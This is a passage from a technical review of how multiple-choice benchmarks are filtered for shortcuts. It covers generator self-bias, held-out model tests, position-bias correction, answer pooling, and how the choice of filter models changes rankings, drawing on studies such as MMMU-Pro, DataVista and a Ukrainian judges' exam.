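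The sources overlap, so the figures add up to more than the total. Wrong keys matter most because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test and gets a point for it, while a model that answers correctly loses one. o3-mini classified about 12% of the generated keys as wrong. Filtering for shortcuts doesn't correct wrong keys, so generated keys need a separate check.

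Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias by combining items from several generators and having the generators reword one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys. When they only combined items, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Some of this reduction is dilution, since a model that wrote a seventh of the items has its full advantage only on that seventh.

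In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair for all three to translate. When the model that had written the texts also scored the translations, it ranked its own first. Across four languages translated into English, each model's translations had a mean rank between 1.12 and 1.22 on its own test, while no rival had a mean rank better than 1.46.

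Their measure of self-bias is a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A negative number means that the model ranks better on its own test than on the others.

| Who scored the translations | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the texts | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| An independent translation metric | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |

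The lower row is the better guide to multiple-choice benchmarks, where no model has to judge the answers. The smaller bias in that row also depended on the language. The independent metric showed no consistent self-bias when the models wrote in English, which they all write well. In less common languages such as Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts were repetitive in their own way. The bias was smaller for the most varied quarter of each model's texts than for the least varied quarter (−0.195 versus −0.296 for GPT).

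Neither of these studies withheld context, so they do not measure how often a model can answer without it. *Shared Imagination* does measure this, but only its context questions resemble the items that a context filter is meant to catch, because its direct questions have no context to withhold. Together, the results suggest that a generator's advantage on its own benchmark comes less from shortcuts than from mistakes in the answer key and, in open-ended tasks, from favourable marking.

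### Using the generator or another family as the filter

A model can check the items it writes by reviewing them or by trying to answer them without the context. Reviewing takes less compute, but it only produces an opinion on whether the context is needed.

In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) used reviews to build a benchmark whose questions combine video, audio, images and text. Gemini 3 Pro wrote each question and had to revise it if anyone could solve it without one of the inputs. It made this check before giving its final output, so it judged how easy the question was to guess while already knowing the answer. A Qwen3 model then checked the finished items for the same faults, and another Qwen3 model graded the evaluated models' answers.

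They chose a second model family as the filter to avoid passing on the generator's biases, but they assumed this benefit without measuring it. Measuring it would have required a comparison with Gemini as the filter, or blind tests of the items that each filter kept. To check the marking, they had Gemini 3 Flash mark four models' answers again. It agreed with Qwen 93% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This supports using Qwen as the judge, but it doesn't test how well Qwen works as a filter.

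The benchmark scores don't show whether Gemini models have an unfair advantage either, though Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they may. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2%, while the best model from another family, Qwen3-Omni, scored 44.0%. But the only proprietary models they evaluated were Gemini models, so the gap may reflect ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored only 23.1%, so coming from the generator's family isn't enough for a high score.

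In *Shared Imagination*, models on average guessed the answers to other models' context questions almost as often as their own, so a strong model from another family should find most of the items that the generator can guess. The generator had a small advantage on its own direct questions, which is a reason to include it on the panel too, in a new session without its notes or the answer key. But using it as the only filter would miss any shortcut that depends on knowledge it lacks.

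### Changing the options instead of deleting the item

Sometimes only a question's options are flawed, and a benchmark builder can keep the question by changing them. After filtering the questions for MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues increased the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

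Yue and colleagues report that the filter and the new options together greatly reduced the accuracy of text-only models. Some of this drop was inevitable, because random guessing gets 24.9% of the four-option items right but only 12.8% of the expanded ones, a few of which have fewer than ten options. Scores with the images also fell, and GPT-4o's went from 64.7% to 54.0%. If GPT-4o could answer 53% of the questions and guessed the rest at random, it would score 64.7% with four options and 59.0% with the expanded set. Slightly more than half of its drop could therefore be due to fewer lucky guesses, and the rest to convincing new distractors.

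GPT-4o does not appear to have benefited from writing the options. Its score fell by 10.7 points, compared with 8.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.2 for the newer version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not write or filter them.

Extra options make guessing harder, but a model that knows who supported the Grange will find "Western farmers" among ten options as easily as among four. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on 1,626 of the ten-option questions without the images. The models scored between 21.6% and 33.0%, where chance is about 10%. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 51.3% with the images, so more than half of its margin above chance did not depend on them.

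The expansion also risks repeating SWAG's problem. In a typical item, a model drafted six of the ten options, and these new options are always wrong. The human reviewers presumably removed obvious signs that a model had drafted them, but the guessing experiment with made-up concepts suggests that they could have missed others.

*Answer pooling*, which Eltahir and colleagues propose in the same paper, needs no new text. It puts the options from several questions about the same passage, image or video into one list and asks the model to match each question with an option, using each option only once. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20 options, so the wrong options for one question compete with the right answers to the others.

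When *N* questions share *M* options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is (*M* − *N*)!/*M*!. With five questions and 20 options, this is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five separate four-option questions.

When the choices include options from other questions, a model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that chose it because the other three options were worse may now prefer an option from another question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the resulting drop in accuracy the *elimination credit*. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles, the credit was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash (95.5% to 92.3%) and 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B (70.4% to 46.7%).

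The drop might also come from the length of the list. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with right answers from unrelated groups of questions. Every text model then did at least as well on QuALITY as in the ordinary format, so length alone did not cause the drop. Some of the drop comes from faulty items, because an answer to one question occasionally fits another. The researchers' screening flagged 7.5% of the pooled QuALITY questions for this. The credit also includes points that a model earned fairly by understanding enough of the passage to rule out three options but not nineteen.

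Pooling makes a benchmark harder, but it does not make the context more necessary. Eltahir and colleagues removed the context and measured what share of their accuracy the models lost in each format:

| What the models no longer saw | Loss with pooled options | Loss in the ordinary format |
|---|---|---|
| The articles in QuALITY | 49% | 56% |
| The passages in RACE | 37% | 43% |
| The images in MMMU-Pro | 36% | 35% |
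| The videos in Video-MME | 27% | 34% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the models lost a smaller share of their score with pooled options. Correcting for chance would widen these gaps, because lucky guesses raise the blind score much more in the ordinary format. The models may lose less with pooled options because several questions and their options, read together, reveal a good deal about the missing passage or video. A benchmark builder who wants the context to matter should therefore filter the questions before pooling them, as Eltahir and colleagues did with QuALITY.

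## Testing the filter on models that took no part in it

Without the context, the models used for filtering score low on the surviving questions partly because the filter removed the ones they got right. To find out whether other models can still answer the questions this way, a benchmark builder needs to test a *held-out model*, one that took no part in writing or filtering them. If its accuracy without the context is well above chance, the filter has left shortcuts that this model can use.

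### A judges' exam filtered with one model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) applies this test to the question bank that Ukraine publishes for candidates to its appellate courts. The bank has 11,990 four-option items with official answers. The models saw only the options, with the question itself withheld as the context.

One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase appears in the Civil Code, so a model that knows the code can choose it without seeing the question. A high blind score on this exam therefore reflects some legal knowledge, but not an ability to answer the questions.

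Simple rules perform poorly. Always choosing A scores 28.9%, and choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for each option's opening words singled out the right answer for only 12.8% of the items.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered each item eight times, with the options shuffled each time. Ovcharov removed items that Haiku got right five or more times, a score that a model guessing independently each time would reach on 2.7% of items. Ovcharov also removed items with fewer than six readable answers. The filter kept 8,128 items, or 67.8%.

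Haiku got 1,419 items right all eight times, and Ovcharov contrasts this with the 0.2 items expected from guessing. The 0.2 figure assumes that a model's repeated answers are independent. Haiku's average accuracy across the eight tries, 38.3%, is better evidence of shortcuts, since guessing would average 25% even if Haiku always repeated its first guess.

Haiku scored 20.4% on the surviving items. GPT-5.6, a stronger model from OpenAI that was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. If it recognised the right option on some items and guessed on the rest, it must have recognised about 35% of the surviving items, or roughly 2,900.

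Most of the other held-out models scored close to chance. The first 12 that Ovcharov tested averaged 27.2%, so reporting only the average would have hidden the problem.

### Correcting for favourite positions

A model can score above 25% without using a shortcut if it favours the position where the right answer appears most often. In the surviving items, the right answer is A 29.0% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time. It scored 29.2%, the third-highest among those 12 models, although the content of the options seems to have had almost no effect on its choices.

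Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model's position habit would earn by itself:

habit = Σ *q*(*j*) × *k*(*j*), summed over the four positions *j*,

where *q*(*j*) is the share of the model's answers at position *j* and *k*(*j*) is the share of right answers there. The model's *excess* is its blind accuracy minus this figure. Llama's habit earns 28.7%, which leaves an excess of only 0.5 points.

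Ovcharov tested 18 held-out models in all, and four had a large excess:

| Model | Blind accuracy | Habit alone | Excess in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 (25.4 to 27.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 (22.9 to 25.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 (9.5 to 11.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 (7.2 to 9.1) |

The other 14 had an excess of at most 3.1 points. Sonnet comes from the same developer as the filter model, while the two models with the largest excess come from OpenAI and Google.

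Ovcharov also ran a check on 400 of the items that did not rely on subtraction, putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the four accuracies. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the right answer at A equals how often it chooses A, and the same holds for the other positions. Those four shares add up to 100%, so the average is exactly 25%, no matter how unevenly the model chooses among the positions.

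Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the right answer first to 65.0% with it last, and averaged 35.7% across positions. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, with an interval of 23.9% to 30.4%, which includes the 25% expected by chance. Shuffling the options at random on every try gives much the same protection against position bias as averaging over positions, because choosing by position then scores about 25%.

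### Memory, prompts and the strength of the filter

The question bank has been public since July 2024, so the stronger models may have seen it in training. To test for this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to give its exact wording, which they could not work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the bank. But neither did better in the blind test on the items whose distractors it had reproduced.

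This evidence against memorisation is fairly weak. So few items qualified that Gemini's true advantage on them could be anything from −20 to +14 points, and Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.6 can answer these items without the question. Prompt wording cannot explain its score, since five versions of the prompt gave between 46.3% and 52.4% on a sample of 400.

The more important limit is that the filter was a single, weaker model. When shown the question, Haiku answered 57.5% of a sample of the surviving items correctly, and GPT-5.6 answered 95.8%. The study shows that filtering with one weak model can leave many shortcuts for a stronger one, but it doesn't test a panel of strong models from several developers. Ovcharov recommends such a panel and accepts that it would keep fewer items.

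A mixed panel would solve the problem only with the right voting rule. If GPT-5.6 joined Haiku and Nova Pro, and the filter removed only the items that at least two of them got right, every item that only GPT-5.6 could answer would stay. To benefit from its strongest model, the filter has to let that model remove items on its own, preferably after several tries with shuffled options.

*MMGist* (2026) shows that a panel can be varied but still weak. It used five models from five developers to measure how often image questions can be answered from the text alone, and each model answered every question eight times. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, so they found many shortcuts. But most of them were their developers' smaller models, including Haiku 4.5. Adding one of the strongest models would probably expose more shortcuts than adding another small one.

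### New distractors and another option format

Ovcharov also tried to repair items by replacing their distractors with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, matched for type and length. The new distractors were real law, so a model could no longer reject them as invented. On 197 items, this reduced Sonnet's blind accuracy from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. Its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

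A score that far below chance means the right answer still stood out, but now in a way that led Sonnet to avoid it. Ovcharov exaggerates in arguing that the repaired items are as exploitable as the originals because someone could reverse the model's choices. With four options, ruling out Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would score 27.7%, hardly better than chance. A model trained on such items might learn to recognise the odd one out and do much better, so a builder who rewrites distractors should run a trained probe afterwards.

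In another trial, Sonnet wrote new distractors for 113 items. It then scored 38.1% blind on those items, compared with 27.4% with the original distractors. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but Ovcharov sensibly advises against using a model from a family that the benchmark will evaluate.

LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss university law exams, has a format that makes it hard to answer from the options alone. All 1,655 of its four-option items list numbered statements in the question and offer options such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet each scored 22.8% when they saw only the options. When they also saw the questions, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%, so difficulty alone does not explain the low scores.

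These options reveal nothing without the question. But when a benchmark withholds only a picture or a passage, the model still sees the numbered statements in the question and may already know which of them are true.

### How much of the filtering carries over

Haiku's filter removed items that other models could answer without the context. On a sample of 200 removed items, 11 of the 12 held-out models scored between 51.8% and 78.9%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always chose A.

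In *DataVista*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a benchmark on videos that present data in animated charts. They had Gemini-3-Flash answer 28,897 candidate questions once each without the video, and removed the 21,804 it got right. They then gave five other models equal numbers of kept and removed questions, matched by video and question type where possible.

| Model, without the video | Kept questions | Removed questions | Difference in points |
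|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 55.6% | 85.6% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 51.5% | 82.0% | 30.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 43.9% | 76.0% | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.5% | 60.0% | 23.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 42.5% | 65.4% | 22.9 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

Xie and colleagues take the differences as evidence that the removed questions are easier for models from several families to answer blind. That is true, but all five models also scored considerably above two simple baselines when answering the kept questions blind. Random guessing would score 20.8% on the finished benchmark, where some questions have more than one right option, and always giving the most frequent answer would score 27.5%.

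Comparing a new model's accuracy on kept and removed questions can also exaggerate how well a filter works. Suppose every question in a four-option pool needs its video, one model guesses on each question, and the filter removes those it happens to get right. A second model chooses the same option as the first half of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. It will be right on 50% of the removed questions but only 17% of the kept ones, a difference of 33 points, even though none of the removed questions could be answered without the video.

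Shared guesses cannot fully explain DataVista's results. The second model in this example would still average 25% over the whole pool, whereas DataVista's models scored well above chance on both the removed and the kept questions. Many questions in each group must therefore have shortcuts.

When a held-out model shares guesses with the panel, its score can also make the benchmark look cleaner than it is. In the same example, if 13% of the kept questions had shortcuts and the second model got 80% of those right, it would score only 25% overall, which would hide the shortcuts. In practice, 10 of Ovcharov's first 12 held-out models chose the same option as Haiku between 42% and 53% of the time, while GPT-5.6 did so only 35% of the time. A held-out model is most useful when its guesses differ from the panel's.

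The remaining shortcuts in DataVista seem concentrated in certain kinds of question. On questions about a video's narrative and design, the five models averaged 48.0% without the video and 53.1% with 50 frames from it. On questions about reading the charts, the frames raised the average from 39.4% to 71.4%.

Eltahir and colleagues reduced the shortcuts in QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles, by removing every question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the article. This removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions, compared with the 15.6% expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B, which the filter had not used, then scored 33% on the remaining questions without the articles, where chance is 25%.

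This result probably looks better than it is, because all three filter models came from Google and Qwen3-8B is a small model. On RACE, another reading benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 47.1% without the passages, the lowest of 11 models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.4%. A stronger held-out model might well have scored above 33% on the filtered QuALITY questions.

There is similar evidence for MMStar, whose filter used eight models. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.6% on MMStar without images, close to chance (about 25%). The same model scored 59.3% without images on AI2D, one of the benchmarks MMStar drew its items from. InternVL2-8B scored 29.2% on MMStar without images. The paper cites these scores as confirmation that MMStar's questions require the images, but results from two small models are not enough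 to show that larger models also need them.

Like trained probes, filter models agree more about which benchmarks have shortcuts than about which items do. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses a majority vote of three models that answer without seeing the question. It also tested each model alone. The datasets with the most shortcuts generally stayed the same, but the flagged items differed between models. One model is therefore enough for a rough comparison of benchmarks, but decisions about individual items need several.

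### MMMU-Pro two years later

A filter can also become outdated as models improve. Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro in 2024 with four text-only models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, Yi-1.5 34B and Mixtral 8x22B. They warned that some shortcuts might remain. In 2026, Asadi and colleagues gave three much stronger models all 1,730 items without the images.

| Model | Right without images | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
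|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 772 | 44.6% | 81.0% |

Asadi and colleagues describe the items as having four options, for which random guessing scores 24.9%. Yue and colleagues reported in 2024 that InternVL2-40B, one of the larger open models, scored 47.4% on the four-option version with the images. Two years later, two models scored slightly higher without the images.

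Better models are only part of the explanation. The lenient 2024 filter left many weak shortcuts, and the benchmark has been public since then, so newer models may have trained on it. Asadi and colleagues also let the models reason at length and did not tell them that the images were missing, which raised GPT-5.1's score. Running the 2024 panel again with the 2026 prompt would help separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a score of 50% on MMMU-Pro no longer shows that a model used the images.

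An older model can be better than a newer one at finding shortcuts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images, but 5 points lower without them. A benchmark builder who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro would have underestimated how well an older model could do without the images.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every item that any of the three models answered correctly without its images, which left 428 items. They warn that this set supports comparisons only among the models used to filter it. A filter repeated with newer models still needs to be tested on models that took no part in it.

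Even the model used as the filter can learn, with further training, to find shortcuts in the questions it kept. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a filter that removed video questions if a base model answered them correctly from the text alone in all three of its tries. On the remaining test questions, the base model scored 19.3% from the text alone, where chance was 25.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning taught it the benchmark's patterns, its text-only accuracy rose to about twice chance.

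### Running the held-out test

A benchmark builder has to decide how to divide the strongest available models between filtering and testing. Using them all in the filter removes the most questions that can be answered without the context, but leaves no good way to check the result. If two developers have models of similar strength, one model can join the filter and the other can test the remaining questions. If one model is clearly the strongest, it is better to hold it out first. If it answers many of the remaining questions without the context, it can be added to the filter, but its later scores will no longer count as a held-out test.

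A practical procedure is:

1. Before filtering, reserve at least three models from families that are not on the panel. Make at least one of them stronger than every panel model. If developers are likely to train on similar questions, also reserve a model that has been through such training.
2. Give them all the surviving items without the context, using the planned evaluation prompt and shuffled options. Give them a random sample of the removed items too.
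3. Report every model's blind accuracy with its 95% interval, alongside the chance level and its accuracy with the context. Draw attention to the highest blind score, which matters more than the average.
4. Measure how often each held-out model chooses the same wrong option as the panel's models. If one does so very often, replace it, because a low score from it means little.
5. Decide in advance how far above chance a held-out model may score before the items need more work. If its answers are used to remove or rewrite items, test the new version with a different model.
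6. Repeat the test when a clearly stronger model appears, and publish the date and model versions with each result. If the filter has to run again, release the smaller benchmark as a new version.

The intervals are useful only if the test has enough items. For a model scoring about 25% on *n* separate items, the 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*) on either side. This is 4.2 percentage points for 400 items, 2.2 for 1,500 and 0.9 for Ovcharov's 8,128. If 7% of a benchmark's items leak, and a model gets 80% of those and 25% of the others right, the leaking items raise its score by less than 4 points, which a test on 400 items could easily miss.

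When several questions share a video or passage, the formula makes the interval too narrow, because a model that can guess one answer may also guess the others. To account for this, Xie and colleagues repeatedly sampled whole videos at random, with all their questions, and measured how much the result varied.

A model's overall score is also more stable than its answers to individual items. When Ovcharov ran Haiku again through a different service with the same settings, it chose the same option on 94.7% of the surviving items, and its score moved only from 20.4% to 20.6%. Repeating the held-out test should therefore give nearly the same overall score, even though the model will correctly answer some items it missed the first time.

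## How the choice of filter models changes scores and rankings

Benchmark builders often want to rank the same models they used as filters. Those models are then tested on questions that were kept partly because they got them wrong, while other models' mistakes did not affect the selection. How unfair this is depends on whether the filter models answered with or without the context.

### Direct and indirect penalties

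A difficulty filter directly lowers the filter model's score. Suppose a model gets 70% of a benchmark's items right with the context, and the builder removes those items. If the model gives the same answers again, it will score 0% on the remaining items.

B's score depends on how similar its mistakes are to A's. If both models have accuracy *a* and the correlation between their results is *r*, the share of items that B gets right and A gets wrong is *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). A's failures make up 1 − *a* of the benchmark, so B's score on the surviving items is

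*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) / (1 − *a*) = *a*(1 − *r*).

Bugaud measured average correlations on VQAv2 of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. At these correlations, B would score 23% if it came from A's family and 33% if it did not, although it is exactly as good as A in both cases.

A context filter lowers A's blind accuracy directly, but it affects A's score with the context only indirectly. Suppose A and B can both find the answer in the picture for 60% of a set of sound four-option items, and otherwise give the answer they would have given blind. Each scores 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%. Once the builder removes the items that A got right blind, A's blind answers to the remaining items are all wrong, so it scores 60%. B still scores 70% if its guesses are unrelated to A's. If B chooses the same option as A half of the time and otherwise picks one of the other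 three at random, it scores about 67%.

The filter also leaves in any questions that B can answer without the context but A can't. It is meant to remove the questions A can answer that way, but comparing A with B is fair only if it also removes those B can.

Ovcharov's results for the Ukrainian judges' exam show how much smaller the indirect effect can be. Without the questions, the filter model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 80.0% on a sample of removed items and 20.4% on the surviving ones, a difference of almost 60 points. The largest difference for any of the first 12 held-out models was 42 points. With the questions, Haiku scored 80.5% on removed items and 57.5% on surviving ones, a difference of 23 points, and three of the 12 held-out models had larger differences. When the two groups are weighted by their true proportions, Haiku scores about 65% on the whole exam and Amazon's Nova Pro 63%,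 but Nova Pro is ahead by half a point on the surviving items. The samples of 400 and 200 items are too small to show that the filter changed the two models' order.

The filter tended to reduce blind accuracy more for models that often chose the same options as Haiku. Across the 12 models, the correlation between agreement and loss was 0.89, but it was 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always chose A. Having the same developer as Haiku did not reliably predict agreement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with Haiku on 42% of items, less often than Nova Pro (50%) or Mistral's Pixtral Large (53%).

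### The same test sets filtered by 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the same test sets with 18 models, one at a time, and compared the resulting rankings. The test sets came from two natural language inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice commonsense datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models ranged from a small MiniBERTa, which scored 60.2% on the full MNLI test, to versions of DeBERTa that scored above 90%.

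They adapted AFLite by training its classifiers only on each dataset's training items, not on the test items to be filtered. They then removed every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, with no limit on the number removed per round. The embeddings came from a copy of the filter model, which they call the *adversary*, fine-tuned on a small part of the training data. They ranked separate copies of the models, fine-tuned on the full training set, and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three AFLite runs.

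The classifiers used embeddings of complete items, so they filtered by difficulty. Stronger filter models generally left items that were harder for every model, although the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets when the filter model was strong. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa (chance is about 33%).

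The ranking also changed with the adversary used for filtering, even when Phang and colleagues excluded cases where a model shared its base with the adversary. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but filtering with strong adversaries greatly distorted the order on MNLI and SNLI.

When a ranked model shared a base model with the adversary, it usually fell several places, except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. None rose. The ranked copies had taken no part in the filtering, so leaving the exact filter model out of a ranking may not keep other models built on the same base from falling.

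Another explanation for the unstable rankings, from Phang and colleagues, is that a strong adversary leaves mostly items that are hard for every model, so scores move towards chance and small differences determine the order. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores were between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained, a score of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points, enough to reorder many of 18 models within a 10-point range.

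This kind of noise probably explains much of the instability, but it does not explain why models did worse when the questions were filtered with their own base model. Random changes would have raised some of them, especially those near the bottom, but none rose.

They found a similar pattern in ANLI, an inference dataset whose items people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those items, while most other models scored near chance. They drew no firm conclusion because only two of their models had been targets in such datasets.

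The filters also tended to keep items that people disagreed about. Five crowd workers labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and the datasets' builders accepted an item only if at least three chose the same label, so agreement is at least 60%.

| Test items | Agreement on MNLI | Agreement on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Kept by the weakest adversary | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Kept by the strongest adversary | 73.2% | 73.2% |
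| Removed by the strongest adversary in its first round | 90.6% | 89.6% |

Some of the disputed items may be hard but fair, while others may be ambiguous or mislabeled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell how many were of each kind. With ordinary accuracy, a model loses a point for choosing a label that two of the five workers also chose. Phang and colleagues think the disputed items can still be useful if the scoring takes the disagreement into account, for instance by asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

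They suggest filtering with a varied group of adversaries, or weighting the items that different adversaries select. Either might spread the penalty more evenly and make the ranking steadier. They did not test this and expect it to cost much more without solving the problem of disputed items, since every adversary had the same tendency. For now, they advise builders to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a benchmark's difficulty by the adversary's score.

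### Filtering with open models and ranking proprietary ones

Benchmark builders can avoid the direct penalty by filtering with models that will not appear in the ranking. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, did this for FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 short factual questions that models answer from memory. The questions have no context to withhold, so this filter selects them by difficulty.

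Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each candidate question using a search engine. Five open-weight models then tried to answer the questions without searching. Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions on which none of the five matched Gemini's answer, and three people checked each remaining question and answer. Of the 15 proprietary models then ranked on these questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 76.4%.

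This avoids selecting questions based on a ranked model's own failures, but mistakes that ranked models share with the filter models can still affect the ranking. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models often make the same mistakes even when they come from different developers, so the filter probably lowers every proprietary model's score. The order can change if it lowers some scores more than others. For example, suppose two proprietary models and a single filter model are each 70% accurate, and the proprietary models' correlations with the filter model are 0.5 and 0.6. By the earlier formula, they would score 35% and 28% on the surviving questions, a difference due entirely to the choice of filter.

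Cheng and colleagues do not name the five open-weight models they used as filters. Google and OpenAI publish both open-weight and proprietary models, so a ranked model could be closely related to one of the filters. Ranking the proprietary models on a sample of the discarded questions too would be a useful check. If the order were much the same, mistakes shared between related models would be less of a concern.

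Gemini 2.5 Pro is also in the ranking, although it supplied the provisional answers and graded the final ones. When its provisional answer was wrong, a panel model that answered correctly would not have matched it, so the filter tended to keep the question. This made the human check essential. Cheng and colleagues report that grading with a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking.

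FACTS Search, another part of the same suite, tests how well models use a search engine. Its developers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching, but still included that model in the ranking. It had the lowest accuracy of the 15 models, at 60.0%. It may be weaker than the others, but the filter also removed every question it had answered from memory, while leaving in any that only other models could answer that way.

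### Removing what any competitor can answer blind

B-Clean, the cleaning procedure from Asadi and colleagues, deals with this imbalance by using every ranked model as a filter:

1. Give each candidate model the whole benchmark without the images.
2. Remove every item that at least one candidate answers correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed items and the benchmark's training set, if it has one, and remove the items this model gets right too.
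4. Test all the candidates on the remaining items with the images.

Asadi and colleagues applied the cleaning, without its optional third step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three benchmarks. It removed 75.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% in MicroVQA, a benchmark on microscope images. The table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after the cleaning.

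| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 to 428 | 76.0% to 67.1% | 68.0% to 68.2% | 81.0% to 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 to 514 | 65.5% to 41.1% | 65.9% to 39.1% | 77.8% to 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 to 240 | 61.5% to 15.4% | 63.5% to 22.1% | 68.8% to 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take the swap as a sign that answers given without vision had partly inflated the original rankings. But the new order depends on about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to show which model is better. The stronger evidence is that GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full MMMU-Pro and lost that lead after filtering.

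Many of the removed items were probably sound. Three models guessing independently would remove 58% of sound items with four options, as in MMMU-Pro, and 49% of those with five, as in MedXpertQA-MM. The models may also have learned something from the images in MicroVQA despite their low scores. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, but the filter kept only items that every candidate had answered wrongly without the image. A model that repeats its wrong answer whenever the image doesn't help will get all those items wrong, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4%.

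All three candidates face this penalty, so B-Clean is fairer to them than a filter based on only one. A fourth model would have an advantage if it skipped the blind test, because the items it can answer by lucky guesses or its own shortcuts would stay in the test set. Adding it to the filter would change the test set, and every model's score would need recalculating. If it guessed independently on the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro items, it would remove about 107 more. Ten models guessing independently would leave less than 6% of a benchmark's sound four-option items. Real models share many of their guesses, so the benchmark would shrink more slowly, but a published score would still be valid only for one list of candidates. B-Clean is therefore better suited to a single comparison of a few models than to a leaderboard that keeps adding them.

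### Leaving filter models unranked or marking their scores

Ovcharov instead set Haiku apart from the other models in the results and drew conclusions about the surviving items from models that had not filtered them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, uses an asterisk to mark models that appear in both the filter and the evaluation. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was in both, but the benchmark's builders also compared 15 models from the filter's five families with three from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). They were concerned that the filter might have raised the scores of related models, so the bias may not always lower scores.

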